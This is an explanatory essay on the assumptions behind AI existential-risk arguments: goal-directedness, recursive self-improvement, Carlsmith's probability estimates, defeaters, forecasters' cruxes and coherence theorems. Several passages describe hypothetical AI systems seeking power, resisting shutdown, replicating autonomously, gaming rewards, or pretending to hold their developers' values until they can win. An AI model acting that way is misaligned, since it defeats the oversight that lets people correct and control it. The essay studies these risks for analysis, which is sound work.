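# Assumptions about agency and recursive self-improvement in AI risk arguments, and the evidence that would defeat them

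## The risk argument and what it means to defeat a premise

Artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually outperform people at the work that gives them power over the world, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. According to several related arguments, the oldest from the 1960s, humans could then lose control of the systems they have built. Most of these arguments draw on two assumptions. The first, about agency, is that capable systems will pursue goals of their own. The second, about recursive self-improvement, is that AI will help build more capable AI, which will then contribute more to building its successors. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers dispute both assumptions.

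Put together from its usual parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capable AI systems will be goal-directed: the best explanation of their behaviour will be that they choose actions for the outcomes those actions bring about.
2. Their goals will differ from what people want.
3. Such goals will give a system reason to seek power, in the sense of resources, influence and continued operation.
4. AI will help to make more capable AI, so capability may grow faster than people can find and correct faults.
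5. Therefore humans may lose control of AI systems, perhaps permanently.

No step requires a conscious machine. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini note in their review of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that what matters is that the systems are very good at tasks that help in gaining power. They also advise readers to take such arguments as trying to show that their conclusion is plausible, which is far from proving it, so step 5 includes the word "may".

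In reinforcement learning, a central training technique, developers do not write a system's goal in directly, which helps explain how step 2 could be true even though people build these systems. The system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process adjusts it to earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. One is that designers reward the wrong thing. A system for a boat-racing game was rewarded for points, and it steered in circles collecting them instead of winning races. The other is that the reward is sound, but the system learns a habit from it that does not fit new surroundings. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. It went on picking them up in places that had no monsters.

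### Where the parts came from

Step 4 is the oldest step in the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

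Much of step 3 comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008). He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, avoiding harm to themselves and acquiring resources. If he is right, step 4 would partly follow from step 1, because a goal-seeking system would try to become more capable.

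In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed two theses. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Orthogonality is the claim that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so greater capability would not by itself bring a system's goals closer to human ones. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also contains a more cautious form of Good's idea, in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself and the process might continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

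*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the most explicit version of the whole argument. It has six premises, and Carlsmith assigns each a probability conditional on the ones before it. The premises are: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and understand what power would do for them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars in damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

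Carlsmith singles out power-seeking from other malfunctions because a capable system that seeks power for an objective people do not share would work against their attempts to stop it. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. He finds it much harder to see how an ordinary malfunction could reach an existential scale before anyone contained it.

### Degrees of agency

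"Goal-directed" in step 1 covers very different machines. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end. A thermostat that gets a better algorithm, and then control of the windows, becomes somewhat better at reaching its target temperature. A system far along the spectrum keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

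The lowest degree of agency that matters here is following an instruction. The system turns a request into a response, and a person decides what the response is for. Translation is one example. Another is a language model writing a business plan on request, which Carlsmith does not count as planning unless the model selects its text to promote an objective of its own.

Planning over many steps is a higher degree of agency. Carlsmith calls this "agentic planning", in which a system has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and carries out the plan. Even AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets this definition, while thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith does not assume that the system maximises anything, that its objectives are simple or long-term, or that it has any objectives left once its task is over. His argument also requires strategic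 awareness, which means that the system's model of the world must represent the effects of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo lacks this because its model covers only the Go board.

A system that can plan may also have a long-range goal, meaning one about the state of the world beyond its current task and session. Much of the danger in step 3 depends on such goals, because power takes time to gather and its benefits come later. Grace gives the example of a chess player with the clock running. If the player cares most about winning this game, it makes no sense to leave and gather resources for playing better chess later.

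These degrees are easy to confuse. Grace doubts that the kind of goal-directedness favoured by commercial demand is the kind that makes most goals dangerous. She imagines a system built from a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house but has no mechanism for finding strange new ways to do it. Carlsmith, who defends the argument overall, considers unclear abstractions in this area one of the most likely ways it could mislead. Showing that a system can carry out a project over hundreds of steps is good evidence that it can plan, but much weaker evidence that it has a long-range goal, because a system with no goal beyond the project could behave the same way.

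### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, found it used with three meanings and named some of the people who use each.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Better models help to some extent in making the next models | Karpathy, Musk |
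| Faster-than-exponential growth | The feedback is strong enough to make the growth rate itself rise | Lambert |
| Full autonomy | AI designs and develops its successor without people | Favaro and Clark |

Requiring only that a technology contribute to its own improvement is a very weak condition, which could describe almost any technology in human history, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Growth faster than exponential is a much stronger condition. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, however large it becomes; to grow faster than that, it must double in ever shorter times. Even then, it need not reach a vertical asymptote, the point at which a curve rises without limit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains.

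Full autonomy and faster-than-exponential growth can each occur without the other. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as occurring when AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. This definition allows human labour to stay constant, so acceleration doesn't require full autonomy. Progress could also slow down even after AI took over all of the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

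That second possibility is a direct problem for Good's "unquestionably". His premises imply a machine that can design a better machine, but not how much better it will be or how much effort the next improvement will take. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated an assumption that would help fill this gap, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the thesis in a survey of some thirty publications, and also shows how one author can use "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic has written of a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound.

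The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Used loosely, it means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. One can worry about step 4 without believing that will happen, because the step depends on how fast capabilities improve relative to how fast people can notice and repair what goes wrong.

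### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Each of the first four steps rests on smaller arguments, few of which are proofs. Most only make their conclusions reasonable, and new information can remove that support even if every original observation remains true. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible and the new information a defeater. The standard division of defeaters into two kinds comes from John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*.

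In his example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that some are not. Herbert might be wrong, but his word is a reason to think the conclusion false, which makes it a rebutting defeater. Next, a reliable friend, Simon, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it is not evidence about the colour of swans, and Herbert may still be right by accident. An undercutting defeater like this one breaks the link between a reason and a conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

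Simon's remark also restores the original belief, because it removes the only objection to it. A defeater can be defeated by another defeater, which can be defeated in turn. According to the summary of Pollock's rules in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2025), a conclusion stands when everything it rests on stands and everything that would defeat it is itself defeated.

Both kinds of defeater occur in the debate about AI. Take the claim that AI already contributes enough to AI research to sustain an acceleration. On the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, that would require each one-unit rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers gives about 9%. This is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the claim false.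 It is partly undercut because the METR note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Cunningham and colleagues also report that AI's contribution has been increasing recently. This doesn't change the estimate for the present, but it means we can't infer from that estimate that no acceleration is coming, and step 4 is about the future.

A common inference is that a self-sustaining loop of AI self-improvement must be running because AI capabilities are growing very fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such loops, offers an undercutting defeater. It concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Capabilities can climb quickly because ordinary research is productive, and where feedback takes time to arrive, a loop that has just become self-sustaining may at first be hard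 to tell from ordinary acceleration. For the same reason, sceptics can't treat the absence of a visible surge as proof that no loop has formed.

Evidence that a conclusion is false counts against every argument for it, whereas an undercutter disables only one inference. Grace lists three reasons that people give for expecting goal-directed systems: such systems are economically valuable, training may produce them unintentionally, and theorems about rational choice may imply that systems will be pushed towards consistent goals. Showing that the theorems don't imply this would remove only the third reason, and someone whose belief in step 1 never rested on the theorems would have no reason to change their mind. Epistemologists disagree about the role of this dependence on a belief's basis. Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutter works only in combination with a belief about what one's original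 belief was based on, and that this makes undercutting fundamentally unlike rebutting. Albert Casullo (2016) rejects Sturgeon's challenge in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*.

Defeat can also be partial, as the philosopher Matthew McGrath notes, when a defeater reduces the support for a belief without destroying it. Most of the evidence about AI is of this kind. Sometimes the reasons on each side are equally good. Pollock describes two equally reliable people coming into a windowless room, one saying that it is raining and the other that it is not. A sensible listener would form no belief about the weather until they had more information.

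### What a defeated argument leaves open

A successful attack on one of the steps does not establish that AI is safe. After an undercutter, the step may still be true for reasons nobody has yet given, and Grace calls the gaps she finds "not necessarily unfillable". If a rebuttal shows that the step is false, step 5 loses that support but may have other support. For example, even if most goals give a system no reason to seek power, Bales and colleagues point out that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. The danger would then not depend on instrumental convergence.

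Carlsmith says at the outset that his report covers one very specific worry among many. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as well as systems with the wrong goals. They accept that blocking an essential step in one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but say that alternative routes and shared weaknesses must be examined before anyone draws a conclusion about the total risk. A claim that advanced AI will be safe also depends on premises about what goals systems will have, what people will do with them and how quickly institutions will react, and those premises can be defeated too.

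## Which premises carry the weight

A premise carries weight if the argument's conclusion loses much or all of its support without it. We can test a premise by supposing it is false, keeping the others, and checking how much of the case remains. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) in effect applies this test to self-improvement. He argues that AI systems may avoid improving themselves because they might be unable to control the goals of their improved successors. But he also calls self-improvement just one of many paths to catastrophe. A system that never improved itself might still hack, deceive people for its own ends or control weapons, and people could use it for bioterrorism.

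The result of the test depends on how strong a version of the premise one removes. Someone can deny that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks and still accept that AI could halve the time its developers need for the next model. The result also depends on what supports the premise. Bales and colleagues point out that a system could start a loop of improvement by improving itself to serve its own goals, or people could start one by using AI to build better AI. If Salib is right, systems would not start the loop, but companies still could.

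### Three versions of the argument

The fast-takeoff version depends most on recursion, because without it there is little reason to expect a takeoff within weeks. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the best-known statements of this version, including Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that occurs over "minutes, hours, or days". The other is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2008 that self-improvement, once past a critical point, would reach superintelligence in weeks or less. At that speed, people would have almost no time to notice a fault, and a single project's system could overtake everyone else's.

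Recursive self-improvement isn't enough for a sudden takeover either, even if it produces an intelligence explosion. Luuk assumes that a superintelligent system already exists and asks what else a fast catastrophe would require. The system must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and misuse that control at once. This could happen if a weapon already existed behind a weak authorisation barrier, or if the system could learn and do everything it needed in software. Luuk argues that if the system first had to invent new biotechnology, the experiments would take too long for the catastrophe to be fast.

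Carlsmith says he puts less emphasis than some other writers on recursive self-improvement, on a very rapid escalation of capabilities and on one actor coming to dominate the world. All six of his premises can be true without recursive self-improvement. Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI could gain power without it. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems could act together, and people might hand over power voluntarily, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Carlsmith's argument does depend on goal-directedness, because his premises are about systems that plan and understand power.

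Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is harder to classify. Its title is a conditional about superintelligence that doesn't specify how the builders get there. A contributor to the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively...* points out that Sable, the AI in a story the book tells, becomes dangerously capable before it has solved its own alignment problem, which is how to build a more powerful successor that shares its goals. In the story, the danger therefore comes before full recursive self-improvement. But the same contributor expects developers to make AI systems improve themselves as soon as the systems are able to, so recursion is still likely on this view.

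Speed matters more to the book's claim that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. A jump from harmless to overwhelming capability would leave people no middle stage in which to learn from failures. If capability instead rises over many years, they may be able to study weaker systems and correct what goes wrong. The claim would then need other support, such as the premise that systems will hide their goals until they can win. The book also needs the premise that alignment will fail, and Yudkowsky has long been pessimistic about alignment. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) cites his 2022 post saying that humanity was not going to solve the problem "or even try very hard".

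| If this premise is false | Fast takeoff (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems are goal-directed | Capability may still explode, but the dangerous aims would have to come from people | Fails, because the premises concern planning systems | Fails as stated |
| Their goals differ from what people want | Fails; rapid progress might even help people | Fails at premise 3 | Fails |
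| Such goals give reason to seek power | Much weaker | Fails at premise 4 | Much weaker |
| AI speeds up its own development | Fails, because a takeoff within weeks loses its cause | Stands, with a lower probability for premise 5 | Mostly stands, but the claim of a single attempt loses support |

All three versions of the argument depend on the premises about agency. Only the fast-takeoff version also depends on recursive self-improvement, so a critic who refutes that premise must still answer the other two.

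### Carlsmith's figures

Carlsmith's argument is the easiest to test because he attached numbers to it in 2021. Each is conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% | The pace of AI progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems might do the same work without agentic planning |
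| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Earlier, smaller failures might prompt a response |
| 5. This grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage is far short of disempowerment |
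| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Carlsmith had not thought about this one very much |

The total is about 5%. If new evidence showed that planning systems rarely seek power, someone might cut the fourth premise from 65% to 20%, which would lower the total to about 1.6% with the other premises unchanged. Someone who instead thought AI progress would be slow enough for people to contain the damage might cut the fifth premise from 40% to 25%, which would lower the total to about 3.2%. The first cut has the larger effect because it divides a premise by more than three, while the second divides one by 1.6. Because the premises are multiplied together, the total changes by the same factor as the premise, so the most important premise to investigate is the one that evidence could change by the largest factor.

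Carlsmith considered his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The probability of the fifth premise, for example, should be estimated for a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Someone who has today's world in mind will probably give too low a figure. When two premises each have a 50% chance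 of being true, the chance that both are true is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they are always true or false together.

Correlation between premises also affects the total when the probability of one premise is lowered. The 1.6% figure applies only if evidence against power-seeking changes the fourth premise alone, but the same evidence would probably suggest that safe systems are easier to build. If it also lowered the third premise from 40% to 25%, the total would be about 1.0%. Changes to the fifth premise could raise the total instead. If power-seeking systems did a trillion dollars of damage in a world where this had seemed only 20% likely, people's defences would probably be worse than they had thought. Raising the fifth premise from 40% to 60% for that reason, with the third back at 40%, gives a total of about 2.4%. These adjustments are only illustrations, but they show that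 the effect of a finding also depends on how it changes the other premises.

The number of premises can also distort the total. People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. He gave the agreement little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that a very short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

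Multiplying the premises' probabilities also covers only one route to the conclusion. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because they could happen even if some of his six premises were false. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that did not meet his definition of planning and strategic awareness might seek power anyway. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He leaves out misuse by people and failures that involve no power-seeking. If some other route had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined risk would be just under 10%, and halving Carlsmith's part would leave more than 7%. Even so, he writes that he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.

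### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout?

Some objections concern how the premises fit together. In a 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the standard argument from two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together they seem to imply that an uncontrollable system could have a goal incompatible with human existence.

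Müller and Cannon reply that "intelligence" means something different in each claim. They argue that a system would need general intelligence to threaten humanity, including the ability to reflect on and change its goals. Orthogonality may be true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But they think it is false of general intelligence, because a system that could reflect on its goals would seek rational and ethical coherence and might not keep its original goal. Their objection is an undercutting defeater because it targets the inference from the two claims to the conclusion.

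One reply is that a system doesn't need the richer kind of intelligence to be dangerous. Deceiving people, designing weapons and making money all take instrumental skill, and a system might be extremely good at them without questioning its goals. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and very little of his argument depends on the word. Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better name for what the argument requires. Restating the argument this way avoids the disputed word, but it must now assume that a system can have these skills without the kind of reflection that would make it safe.

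Another reply accepts that the system can reflect but denies that reflection must change its goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose objective is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that winning is right, even after it had learned what people mean by "right". A system could understand that its goal was immoral and still pursue it. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any transformative self-examination, so it is unclear why we should expect it of AI systems.

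I think these replies defeat the charge of equivocation, but a narrower objection remains. Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. Carlsmith, crediting the point to Chalmers, accepts that the two could still be strongly correlated in practice. The important question is which goals training will produce in real systems, and we can't answer it from orthogonality.

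*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, similarly accuses them of putting their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The same remedy is available. If their argument still works when it names particular abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, it does not depend on that definition.

### A map of the objections

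Grace sorts objections by the premise they attack. In her outline, the basic case requires three premises: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The third premise could be true because AI might destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or because it might gradually accumulate more power and resources than people have. An objection to the rapid route alone therefore doesn't defeat the premise.

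For each objection, Grace describes what the world might look like if it were correct. For example, if economic demand favours only weak forms of goal-directedness, there may be AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable or win an election for the Democratic party. They would make plans and forecasts, like someone doing a job, but would not try to control everything that might help.

Grace's objections to the second premise concern how far a system's values can be from human values before the result is a disaster. She notes that people's values also differ from each other's, and that most people with bad values still behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile", since leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a terrible future. Grace answers that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, because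 a face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose. If AI learns values the way it learns faces, its errors may be small.

Grace acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. If her objection is right, someone who heard a description of a system's intentions could not tell whether they belonged to an AI or a person. This prediction is useful, but a system that was pretending would seem to satisfy it too.

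### What an observation is worth

The premises are easier to test than the prediction of a catastrophe decades away, especially when they are split into smaller claims. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the futures in question can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged for plausibility. This is a fair point about a distant catastrophe, but some of the claims behind the prediction concern things researchers can look for in existing models. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, includes one such claim, that some systems will know what they are and will be able to tell training from real use.

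How much an observation should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was if the premise is true compared with how likely it was if the premise is false. Suppose that someone gives the fourth premise a 50% chance. They then observe several years in which companies use planning systems widely without any serious case of power-seeking. They think this had a probability of 0.3 if the premise is true and 0.6 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of the premise is

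(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45, or about 33%.

The observation is evidence against the premise but is far from refuting it. The same evidence would lower Carlsmith's probability for the fourth premise from 65% to about 48% and, with the other premises unchanged, his total to about 3.8%.

If an observation is equally likely whether or not the premise is true, it should not change the premise's probability. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term goals of its own might behave well long after deployment, until seeking power became worth the risk. Someone who is sure that a power-seeking system would do this can't count good behaviour as evidence of safety. But if good behaviour would not lower their estimate, bad behaviour can't raise it. In the example above, a serious case of power-seeking would have raised the probability from 50% to about 64%. Weighted by how likely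 each outcome was, 33% and 64% average to the original 50%.

### What forecasters expected to change their minds

In April and May 2023, researchers tried to find the observations that would matter most to people on both sides of the AI risk debate. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* and published it in full as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. The sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events.

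The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the greater attention policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

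The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress brought no such finding. Yet the researchers calculated that the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points.

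A single answer could change one person's estimate more than that average suggests. In the institute's example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. For a sceptic starting at 1%, a yes to a different question might raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no might lower it to 0.41%. The most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. Concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research, and sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were not strong cruxes for either group.

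The disagreement was largely about what happens after AI becomes powerful. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their median estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. With only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is. It suggests that careful argument between informed people may change their views very little. Rosenberg (2025) published the project in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

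Larger surveys have often asked when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers that Bales and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. The forecasters' study suggests that agreement on such a date would do little to resolve disagreement about AI risk, because its two groups nearly agreed about powerful AI by 2100, yet their risk estimates still differed more than a hundredfold.

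More recent work on the reasons people give supports the same conclusion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast capability will arrive or whether people could recover from failures. The method covers only what podcast guests chose to say, and human coders checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of thirty speakers. If the pattern is general, a new fact about present models will change someone's estimate of the risk only if it also changes their view of what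 later models will do.

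## Whether rationality theorems show that capable AI will have goals

The coherence argument is an attempt to prove mathematically that capable systems will be goal-directed. An agent with inconsistent preferences may make a series of trades, each acceptable to it at the time, that leave it with less of something it values. Proponents argue that a capable system would avoid such losses, so its preferences must be consistent, and that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. If they are right, capable systems will be goal-directed however people build them and whatever people train them to do.

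### From axioms to maximisers

A utility function gives each outcome a number representing how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose an agent gives 10 to a sunny day at the beach, 0 to a rainy one and 6 to a day at home. With a 70% chance of sun, the beach has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent goes. With a 50% chance, its expected utility is 5, so the agent stays at home.

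In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
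- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't show whether any real agent satisfies the axioms. Money pumps are meant to give a reason to expect that agents will. The simplest one involves an agent that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, which leaves it with its original apple and three pennies less.

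The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that writers on AI have built on such cases:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
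2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they maximised expected utility.

Writers usually then say that such systems will look goal-directed, seek resources and resist shutdown. Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro offered a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

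### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley argues that the first premise is false. He examined the theorems cited for it and found none showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents that satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximised expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
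| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

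A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley replies that these arguments depend on assumptions about how agents choose, so they are not theorems. He adds that the arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness. If nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences, those three arguments also lose their support.

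Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the title in comments under Thornley's essay. He said that all theorems have assumptions, and he proved a small theorem of his own: if an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and no cycle of switches can extract money from it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley answered that ruling out circular preferences falls far short of establishing expected-utility maximisation. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics, and Shah accepted that no theorem derives a utility function from the absence of dominated strategies alone. But he thought it unreasonable to expect a summary in English to list every assumption. One of the replies to the essay that Thornley later collected was that the mistake is benign, and whether that is true depends mostly on completeness.

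### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent faced with two options has to do something, but its preferences can still violate completeness. It can lack a preference between the options in two ways, which Thornley separates by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

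Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a one-dollar bill attached, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but doesn't rank B against either. It starts with A, and someone offers it B in exchange. Its preferences don't rule out the swap, so it may accept. The same person then offers A-minus for B, and again it may accept. It now has A-minus when it could have kept A, and it knew about both offers from the start.

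The agent with the fruit paid each time because it preferred what it was getting. Here the agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither, so it can avoid ending up worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. By the time of the second offer, the agent has turned down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent refuses it and keeps B, which it does not consider worse than A. It still has no preference between B and A-minus, and could take either if it had not already turned down A.

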